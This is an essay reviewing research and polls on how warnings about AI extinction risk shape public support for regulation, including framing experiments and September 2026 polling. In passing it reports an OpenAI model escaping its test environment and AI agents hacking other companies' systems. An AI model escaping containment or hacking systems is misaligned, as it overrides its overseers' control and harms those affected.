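Best-worst choice is good at separating messages that people would otherwise rate about the same. Asked to rate warnings about jobs, children and extinction from one to ten, many respondents would give all three an eight, but this method makes them pick the best and the worst. It does this by discarding all information about how good the messages are overall.

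Suppose that four messages would raise support for AI regulation by 12, 10, 8 and 5 percentage points. People who judged them accurately would always pick the first as best and the last as worst. If the effects were instead 2, 0, −2 and −5 points, people would make the same choices and the scores would be identical. The last message is well worth using in the first case but backfires in the second, and a campaigner can't tell from its negative score which case she is in.

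The ranking also depends on people's ability to predict what would move them, and the petition signatures in Battiston and colleagues' study suggest that they are bad at this. Each theme also had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could greatly lower its average. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of a message in which someone says that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme mattered more than the style of the message, and extinction did come last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

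The ranking can still help a campaigner who has room for only one message, but the test did not measure backfire, fatalism, dismissal or suspicion of hype.

### Whether fear of death explains the ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low rank of extinction. The main one is terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defensive. They also argue that people underestimate how fast AI could improve because they have poor intuition about exponential growth, and that people have trouble engaging with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. All three explanations predict that extinction will rank low, so the ranking can't show which is correct, and the survey measured none of them.

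The fear-of-death explanation fits the ranking rather badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction remind people of mass death, yet they did better than messages about mental health or inequality. Inequality has little to do with death and was among the weakest themes. Messages about children did very well, and participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. The theory might account for the messages about children if people protect themselves only from thoughts of their own death, but a weapon of mass destruction could kill the reader too.

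A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction from AI is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi found that people rated it as less likely than present harms even after reading five headlines about it. People who consider a danger remote have no need to defend themselves against it and just find other messages more relevant.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers might randomly assign people to read either that AI will kill everyone or that it will permanently take control but leave everyone alive and comfortable. If fear of death causes the resistance, the first text should provoke more of it than the second, even among people who consider the two outcomes equally likely. The researchers would also need to ask some participants again later, since the retreat into an existing worldview should not appear immediately.

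Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered Raine's death. The timing suggests that the story of one boy's death raised interest in regulation more than years of extinction warnings had, though people search for whatever is in the news, and searching for regulation doesn't show support for it. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative and note that a burst of news coverage can easily distort it.

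### Plain speaking or everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to begin with jobs and children and to use the resulting anger to push for general rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies. They argue that these rules could later be extended to catastrophic risks. Soares and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead advise saying openly that AI may kill everyone and asking for measures in proportion to that danger.

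The two sides disagree partly about what it would take to prevent a catastrophe. If audits and liability are enough, it hardly matters whether voters demand them because they fear chatbots or because they fear extinction. But if governments have to stop companies from building the most powerful systems, campaigners will at some point have to explain why, since few people would accept such a costly measure just to protect children from chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy could stall at age limits and parental controls. Soares, who thought even SB 1047 was too meek, would not be surprised if it did.

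They are also talking about different audiences, so both sides could be right. Trippenbach and colleagues want a mass movement that makes AI a priority for voters, while much of Soares's evidence comes from conversations with officials and security professionals. An official may have an hour to hear an argument and some power to act on it, unlike a voter who sees a post between two videos.

The evidence that everyday harms mobilise people is weaker than the ranking suggests. Jobs was the top theme, but people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a warning about jobs made people want politicians to intervene but didn't make them more willing to sign a petition. The evidence for plain speaking is no stronger, because the Harvard audience had largely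 accepted the danger before Soares began.

Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners can talk about extinction without making people care less about present harms. Based on focus groups in July and August 2026, Engagious recommends starting with problems people already recognise, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. The message then moves to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only after that to catastrophe. Engagious reports that this sequence worked with conservative and liberal men and women.

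If that is right, much of the dispute is about the order of the points. But Engagious did not randomly assign some groups to hear the same points in reverse, so the order may not matter at all. A fair test would give one group an extinction warning, another a message about everyday harms, two more groups both messages in opposite orders, and a control group neither. It would have to measure support for a demanding policy, such as a halt to the most powerful systems, as well as for popular ones like audits. If it asked only about audits, the everyday message might do as well as the extinction warning without winning any support for the measures that Soares thinks necessary.

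### Measuring helplessness

One of the most common complaints about extinction warnings is that they leave people feeling powerless, but researchers have hardly tested this. None of the five main studies described here reports whether people thought anything could be done about the danger. In an Oxford experiment with fearful and hopeful articles, researchers came closer by asking participants whether regulation would work.

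FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) includes questions that would be suitable for measuring fatalism. FrameWorks, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read short messages about bias in AI or, in the control groups, no message. They were then asked how confident they were that society could reduce that bias, with separate questions about the government and companies. Separate questions are useful because a person may have lost confidence in politicians but still believe the bias can be reduced.

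In one of the messages, readers learned that companies put profit above the public interest and that society was failing to stop them. Another contained nearly the same criticism, followed by a description of a better future and the decisions that would lead to it. Researchers could run the same comparison with extinction in place of bias to find out whether a bleak message lowers people's confidence and whether a plan restores it.

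The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. This is sensible advice for AI bias, where developers can correct their data and check whether the results improve. It is harder to apply to extinction, because the people warning about it often think disaster is likely if nothing changes. Even if they avoid calling it inevitable, they can't honestly make it sound like a routine problem.

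Researchers would also need to ask what people believed before they read a warning. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted whether they wanted to prevent or ignore threats such as climate change and AI. The study did not test messages, so it can't show that a warning makes anyone fatalistic. But it means that some people who seem hopeless after reading an extinction warning will have been hopeless already.

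## Does adding a solution change the reaction?

If people reject extinction warnings because they see no way out, offering a believable solution should prevent much of that rejection. The closest test of this idea for AI is Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, which she summarised in the forum post *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She had one summer for the work and took several questions from polls published in 2023.

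Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article she had written. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they escaped human control. The fear article covered only these risks. The hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

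The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article. Among the fear article's readers, 9% rated the risk to humanity's survival as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Roniger attributes the increase mainly to the fear readers felt. But readers also found the article less credible, which partly offset the increase.

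All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an advantage of 0.22 standard deviations, which is the difference between health warnings with and without a statement about efficacy. It would usually have missed an advantage half that size.

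The fear article won support, although Witte's model predicts that a frightening message without a remedy will win none. The survey may have supplied the remedy by asking people who had just read about the danger about an agency that might prevent it. Someone who sees a frightening video is not then asked about such an agency.

Belief that regulation would work helped explain the hope article's result, as did the article's greater credibility. Feeling hopeful did not help explain it, and people who felt more afraid were more supportive of regulation. This suggests that offering a solution helps by convincing people it would work rather than by making them feel hopeful, but the evidence is tentative because Roniger did not randomly assign people's beliefs about regulation.

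For a six-month pause in some AI development, however, the fear article raised support the most, and readers who felt more hopeful tended to support the pause less. Readers may have thought the promising efforts described in the hope article made a pause unnecessary. If so, the same reassurance could raise support for moderate measures while lowering it for drastic ones.

Readers of the fear article were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about AI risk, which suggests they were not trying to avoid the subject.

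Roniger calls the work "highly imperfect" and says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She used only one article per condition, so an oddity of wording could account for any of the differences. A bigger problem is that the hope article both described remedies and presented the danger more optimistically than the fear article did, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. No one seems to have repeated the experiment, so it is best read as a pilot study.

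### Hope about a remedy and optimism about AI

A hopeful message about AI can mean at least two things. Someone who is hopeful about a remedy may think that the danger is enormous and that a treaty could avert it, while someone who is optimistic about AI may think there is little danger to avert. *Neither hope nor fear*, a paper on messages about wildlife conservation, points out that hope requires an uncertain future, and that researchers who use hope and optimism interchangeably can't properly compare their results.

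Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested optimistic messages about AI in an experiment with 2,142 American participants. Some read about how AI could save energy, others read about how much energy it consumes, and a control group read neither. The positive texts raised people's confidence that AI would be good for the environment by 20.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100. They also lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 4.2 points.

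The paper's summary presents this as a finding, but the evidence for it is weak. Overall, the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), even on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. It was significant only for the version attributed to journalists. The negative texts raised support for regulation by 5.4 points, which was significant on the same test.

Even if the drop is real, it doesn't show that describing a remedy is risky, because readers learned that AI is useful, which is a reason to regulate it less. A campaigner who begins by praising AI's benefits to sound balanced might lose a little support, but one who describes a safety law has no reason to expect the same.

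Good news about the danger is more of a concern. In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years, and Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, examined whether such progress would motivate people. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about the pace of progress. The optimistic message left readers feeling less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one, which made them less motivated to help cut emissions. It also did not increase their sense of efficacy.

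These results give reason to worry about complacency, but they don't show a backfire, because readers of the optimistic message were compared with readers of the pessimistic one. The optimistic message was also about progress already made. The AI equivalent would be saying that companies have become much better at controlling their models, which is very different from saying that a law could stop them from building models they can't control. Roniger's hope article, which describes promising efforts, falls somewhere between the two.

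Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that distinguished two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt about climate change. Constructive hope was the belief that "humanity will rise to the occasion", while false hope included the belief that nature will take care of global warming. Constructive doubt included the belief that most people are unwilling to act, while fatalistic doubt was the belief that humans can't affect the climate at all. People with constructive hope or constructive doubt were more willing to contact officials, sign petitions and support climate policies, while people with false hope or fatalistic doubt were less willing.

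The survey was correlational, but it suggests that campaigners don't have to make people cheerful. Pessimists have a reason to write a letter if they think politicians will do nothing about AI unless voters force them to, but not if they think no law could ever restrain AI.

### When people dislike the remedy

A remedy can also lead people to deny the danger. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) argue that people who dislike the usual solution to a problem have a motive to doubt that the problem exists. In one of their experiments, Americans read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), only 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied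 on the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats.

Liberals did something similar in an experiment on crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how common violent break-ins were when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

Solution aversion, like reactance, is a reason to doubt the usual advice to add a concrete remedy. A reader who hates the idea of an international body policing computers can avoid supporting a detailed, workable treaty by deciding that AI isn't dangerous.

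The evidence is fairly thin, however. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants. If the climate experiment included 60 Republicans, split evenly between the two policies, the true gap in belief could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 percentage points. Both groups also read about a policy, so the comparison can't show whether reading about regulation lowered belief in the forecast or reading about the free market raised it.

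Party loyalty is another possible explanation. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that most Republicans believed in climate change in 2014 and 2016, and that both voters and politicians supported policies from their own party. A Republican may therefore object to a carbon tax mainly because Democrats propose it. Campbell, Kay and Hornsey later joined Voelkel and colleagues in testing the ten most-cited climate messages, and the effects differed little between the parties.

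So far there is little sign that Americans deny the danger of AI because they dislike regulation. Roniger mentions that Republicans tend to see more risk from AI than others do but support regulating it less. If solution aversion were strong, they should see less risk. The parties are also close on policy. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found gaps of only two to six points between Democrats and Republicans on its main safety questions. That could change quickly if one party took up AI safety as its own cause.

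Wording may also help. The conservatives in Engagious' focus groups distrusted bureaucracy and were unenthusiastic about the idea of "more regulation". They were more receptive to specific measures, such as requiring companies to have a switch that can turn off an AI system in a crisis.

### One warning with four remedies

The word "solution" can mean very different things. The table shows four remedies a campaigner might add to this invented warning: "Companies are racing to build AI far smarter than any human. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and it could kill everyone."

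| Remedy | Added text | Belief it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a legislator | "Ask your representative to vote for the AI safety bill. It takes five minutes, and 4,000 people in this district have already written." | Self-efficacy, then collective efficacy |
| Safety standard | "Congress can ban the release of any system that fails an independent safety test, as it does with new medicines." | Response efficacy |
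| Pause | "Governments can stop companies from training more powerful systems until scientists know how to control them." | Response efficacy, without a technical fix |
| Treaty | "The United States and China can agree to stop together, and inspect each other's data centres." | Collective efficacy among governments |

Writing the letter is the only one of these that a reader can do alone, and researchers have tested it on a large scale for climate change. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 short messages and exercises among 31,324 Americans. Participants could write a letter to a representative, and the researchers delivered the letters. In the control group, which had watched a video about tying knots, 41% wrote one. The intervention that increased letter writing the most presented protecting the environment as patriotic. It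 raised the odds of writing a letter by 27%, which would bring the share to about 47%.

In the most consistently effective intervention, people learned about successful campaigns and were told that taking part would make them happier. This raised an overall measure of political action by 6 percentage points and a measure of public action, such as joining groups and marches, by 10 points. An intervention that combined frightening predictions with solutions was less effective.

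That is discouraging for anyone who plans to add a hopeful sentence to an extinction warning, but it may not apply to AI. Nearly everyone has heard of climate change, so describing the threat again may add little, whereas many people have never heard a serious argument that AI could kill them. We also don't know whether any of these gains last. Goldwert and colleagues found no lasting effects, but only a quarter of participants returned two weeks later, too few to detect them.

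Campaigners against AI data centres have already won some victories. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* mentions a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people.

The same essay describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, extinction scored 14 and environmental harm scored 100. The essay's explanation is that people act on harms they think they can fight. That fits the idea of collective efficacy, but extinction is also less familiar and less believable than a noisy data centre. The index is relative too, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that reading about extinction put people off acting. More than a quarter of all participants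 signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Safety standards are the most popular remedy that governments would carry out. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose, they preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But people may judge a new rule by what they think of existing ones. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements on AI was closely linked to whether people considered the European Union's planned rules adequate. A campaigner who proposes a standard may have to explain why the current law isn't enough.

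Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative and the wording. Voters who rejected a ban in favour of standards still preferred a temporary ban to having no rules, by 63% to 17%. And 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled, which amounts to a ban if nobody can show that yet. Since 66% chose standards over a ban and 82% agreed with this condition, at least 48% must have done both. Some may have agreed only because people tend to say yes to statements in surveys. Others may have preferred the condition because, unlike a plain ban, it gives a reason for stopping and a way to start again.

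A treaty is the hardest remedy to achieve, and support for it varies by country. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, varying the features at random to estimate how much each feature mattered. People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but international to national rules by only about 3. Americans had no clear preference between international and national rules, and people in China preferred national ones.

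For some readers, though, a treaty makes the remedy more believable. Several conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. These men would see a domestic pause as useless or harmful, so the text about China would do more to convince them than any detail about how American inspectors would work.

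None of these figures measures whether people think the remedies would prevent extinction. No pollster or researcher mentioned here has added these four remedies to the same warning and measured whether people felt less helpless.

### How to be honest about the chances

Many people who warn about extinction also say that nobody has a proven technique for controlling AI that is smarter than humans, so they can't truthfully tell readers that a technical solution exists the way a vaccine does. But they can suggest a political one, because governments may be able to stop companies from building such AI even if engineers don't yet know how to make it safe.

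Each remedy needs to be described carefully. "Safety tests will protect us" is misleading if no company knows how to build a system that deserves to pass. "A company whose system fails the test may not release it" is accurate, though it leaves out the danger from systems that companies use internally before release. It is also accurate to say that a pause would give researchers more time, but it would solve the problem only if they used that time successfully.

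Campaigners can also say that a remedy may fail and still be worth supporting. Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Calling the treaty the solution would be false, because a 10% chance would remain, but it would halve the danger. Admitting this is compatible with hope, because people can hope for an outcome that is uncertain.

Pessimists who believe that audits and incident reports would barely reduce the risk can't honestly present them as the answer to an extinction warning, however popular they are. They can call these measures a first step, but readers may reasonably ask what should follow.

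Encouraging language may not achieve much by itself. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis* reports two studies based on a bleak scientific report about the climate. Adding more language about efficacy did little to strengthen people's intentions or sense of control, apart from modest gains among Democrats. Specific facts may work better, such as how many people have written to a representative or which campaign has already won. Readers can check such facts, so a real version of the invented warning would need a true figure in place of its 4,000 letters.

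### The experiment that is missing

To test whether a solution changes the reaction to an extinction warning, researchers would have to vary the danger and the solution separately, which Roniger did not do. Half the participants could read an extinction warning and half a neutral text about AI. Within each half, the researchers would randomly add one of the four solutions, or none, to each participant's text, making ten groups. Several writers should produce different versions of every text, so that the result doesn't depend on one badly written article.

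The experiment would have to be very large. Suppose that the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting that a remedy has 0.1 standard deviations more effect after a warning than after a neutral text. With 3,136 people in each group,

standard error of the interaction = √(4/3,136) ≈ 0.036

and an effect of 0.1 is 2.8 times that, which is what an 80% chance requires. Ten groups would need 31,360 people, almost exactly the number who took part in Goldwert and colleagues' climate study, so the experiment is expensive but feasible.

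A week before the experiment, the researchers would ask everyone how they felt about each remedy. After the experiment, they would measure belief in the danger, confidence in each remedy, and fatalism. They would also measure support for all four remedies, since reading about a safety standard might make people less interested in a pause. They would offer to deliver a real letter, and repeat the questions a month later.

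If the warning alone left people more fatalistic than the neutral text did, critics of extinction warnings would be right about fatalism, but they would be right about backfire only if the warning also lowered support or produced fewer letters. If adding a remedy reduced fatalism but left support unchanged, campaigners would still have a reason to include it, because hopeless supporters may not stay active for long. A remedy can also go wrong through solution aversion or complacency, which the questions about belief in the danger would tell apart. Solution aversion would appear as a drop in belief among people who had disliked the remedy a week earlier, while complacency would appear mainly among people who had liked it.

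## Polls and political action after the extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, extinction warnings reached far more people than any experiment could, but there was no control group. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him the next day. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

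Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling on companies to control how fast they make AI more capable. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill on 3 September, before Coxon resigned, and formally unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. President Trump dismissed the warnings, but some other politicians echoed them. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

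### What the September polls asked

The first major poll came within a week. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes Public First's online survey of 2,064 American adults, conducted for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September. The risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity was almost certain according to 17% of respondents, significant according to 20% and moderate according to 26%, a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Asked about policy, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits.

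CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. While 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down. Even more people, 86%, supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed.

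The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

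The people in these large majorities may not all fear the same thing. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm autonomously. Someone worried about terrorists using a chatbot can sincerely say that AI threatens human survival without accepting Hubinger's warning, which was about losing control of the AI itself.

### Whether the warnings changed people's minds

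SmarterArticles writes that "the belief rose on cue" after the warnings. It compares an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, with a September 2026 poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk. But the pollsters asked different questions, and answers about extinction depend heavily on the question.

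YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a later survey that asked 1,110 adults about the same possibility. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI. A few months later, Jain reported how many voters thought extinction from AI was likely.

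| Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race (MarketingProfs) | 36% |
| October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity (SmarterArticles) | 53% |
| March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI (Jain) | 27% |
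| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Anadolu Agency) | 63% |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University) | 73% |

The swings in these figures are much more likely to come mostly from differences in the questions than from changes in opinion, since belief in the danger would have had to halve between October and June and then more than double by September. Hubinger, whose estimate is a little over 10%, could truthfully tell POLITICO's pollsters that the risk was moderate and tell Jain's that extinction was not likely, which would put him among the 63% but not the 27%.

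People also readily agree that many different things might end the world. In an older YouGov survey, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% said the same of an act of God, 44% of AI and 25% of an alien invasion. The last figure probably overstates how many Americans seriously expected aliens. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults some of YouGov's questions about AI in other formats and found much less worry. Asking "How concerned are you?" tends to produce high figures, because a person can be concerned about something she considers very improbable.

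Pollsters repeated only a few questions closely enough to allow a comparison. One is Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" was 44% in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 53% after the warnings. The March poll had 1,397 participants and a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin for the difference between the two is

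√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

so the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3. The warnings therefore didn't produce a large shift on this question. That isn't very surprising, because a person can come to fear extinction while still expecting AI to help with her emails. The big change came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026.

The other repeated question is YouGov's, on whether people are concerned about AI ending the human race. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. Three years later, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported 61% and 44%. Over that long a gap, the rise among liberals could have many causes besides the September warnings. The conservative figure shows no sign of a backfire, but it also suggests that three years of warnings had won over few conservatives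 on balance.

Other September polls also showed a party divide. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. The warnings don't seem to have created this divide, since 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were already very concerned about AI in Quinnipiac's March poll. Despite this difference in worry, the parties seem to have largely agreed on what to do before September, as the AI Policy Institute found much smaller gaps on safety policy in June.

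### An apparent fall in support for a pause

A critic of extinction warnings could easily make the opposite mistake and present the lower support for a pause in the September 2026 polls as a large backfire. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. In September 2026, 48% told POLITICO's pollsters that they wanted a pause, and 30% told Quinnipiac's that companies should stop.

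The answer options probably explain the difference. POLITICO's pollsters had respondents choose between a pause and continued development with significant benefits. Quinnipiac's offered slowing down as a separate answer, and nearly half of respondents chose it. Without that option, some of them would presumably have chosen stopping instead.

Support for regulation was already high before the warnings. In a Fox News poll published in May, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In a January Fox News poll, 59% said AI was moving too quickly, close to AP-NORC's 64% in September. A further rise from figures this high will be hard for pollsters to detect.

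Even a clear change would be hard to attribute to the warnings, because news of AI agents hacking other companies' systems was spreading at the same time. Quinnipiac also mentioned rogue agents when introducing its results. A person who became worried in September might have been reacting to Coxon, the hacking, the chief executives' call for a slower pace or electricity costs. Comparing people who had and hadn't heard of Coxon would not solve the problem, because people who follow AI news differ from those who don't. In the older YouGov survey, for example, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

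The polls can still rule out an extreme backfire. If blunt warnings from inside the companies had made most people dismiss the danger or give up on regulation, polls taken in the following three weeks should have found far less concern and support for regulation than they did. They could have missed a backfire of a few points, or one confined to a small group.

### How much room the polls leave for fatalism

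Landymore describes the 17% who are "almost certain" that AI will destroy humanity as quite fatalistic. Some of them may be, but the question didn't cover whether anything could prevent the disaster.

Quinnipiac's figures give a better idea of how far fatalism could have eroded support. If 73% of people are concerned about human survival and 86% support independent safety standards, then at least 59% are in both groups (73 + 86 − 100), so at least four in five of the concerned people support standards (59 ÷ 73 ≈ 81%). The question also mentioned slower development as a drawback, which gave people who thought standards were useless a reason to say no.

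This counts against the strong form of mass fatalism, in which frightened people stop wanting the government to act, but it doesn't show that they expect the government to succeed. The Future of Life Institute found that Americans saw the development of advanced AI as inevitable but still wanted it slowed and heavily regulated. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 36% of voters were confident in January that the federal government could properly regulate AI, down slightly from 39% in 2023. If that was still true in May, when 77% called regulation urgent, at least 41% of voters (77 − 36) wanted urgent regulation from a government they weren't confident could do it properly.

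In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 79% of voters said that they controlled technology and 20% that it controlled them. This is the best-known question about control, but it is less useful than it looks because voters were probably thinking of their phones. Someone can be sure that she can put her phone down without knowing how anyone would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

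### Whether people believe the warnings and do nothing

SmarterArticles makes this claim most forcefully. It argues that if most Americans really thought AI might destroy humanity, there would be enormous petitions, boycotts and a bloc of single-issue voters, but "nothing happened".

The essay appeared on 12 October, barely a month after Coxon's resignation, but much of its evidence is older than the resignation and so cannot show how people responded to the September warnings. The London march of about 300 people, which the essay calls the most exact measure of the gap between belief and behaviour, took place on 28 February. The Gallup survey in which AI was missing from people's worries dates from March, and the finding that 85% of chatbot users considered chatbots helpful dates from October 2025.

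Using a chatbot is weak evidence that someone is indifferent to AI risk. One person giving up ChatGPT has no noticeable effect on whether a company builds superintelligence, just as one person giving up flying has no noticeable effect on the climate. Someone worried about AI can reasonably keep using ChatGPT and vote for a candidate who would regulate it.

The little evidence from after the warnings suggests that street protests were small. Ortutay and Sanders's article includes a photograph of "a small group of people" holding signs outside New York's City Hall on 5 October, before a City Council hearing on AI safety, but one photograph can't establish how many people protested overall. There seem to be no public figures on how many people wrote to legislators about extinction or gave money to campaign groups that autumn, and campaigners could help by publishing theirs.

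Most voters ranked other issues above AI in the midterm elections on 3 November. About four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI. AI may have mattered to many voters, but it can't have been the top issue for most of the people who told pollsters in September that they feared for human survival.

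### What a list of issues leaves out

Gallup's March survey is often misread. It asked people how much they worried about sixteen issues, but AI was not one of them, so it did not measure worry about AI. Health care came first, with 61% worrying a great deal. SmarterArticles infers that Gallup had found no reason to include AI.

But people can rate only the issues they are asked about. If a pollster asked Americans to pick the country's biggest problem from a list without AI on it, AI would score zero whether 1% or 40% of them considered it the biggest problem. Pollsters often keep the same list for years to make results comparable, so a new issue can become important to the public long before it is added.

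Pollsters change the lists of issues they offer voters. Echelon Insights gave voters 15 options for the biggest issue facing the country in its *January 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) and 16 in its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026). When pollsters include AI, its rank depends on which other issues they list. Blue Rose Research (2026) offered 39 issues in January, and AI came 29th, although it had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. A campaigner could truthfully quote either result and leave a very different impression.

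An open question, which asks people to name the most important problem in their own words, avoids some of this. But it can miss concern about AI, since a truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will replace him may just answer "jobs".

### Why so few people act

Low action has at least three possible explanations, and each implies a different remedy. People may care more about other things, have had no obvious opportunity to act, or think that acting is useless.

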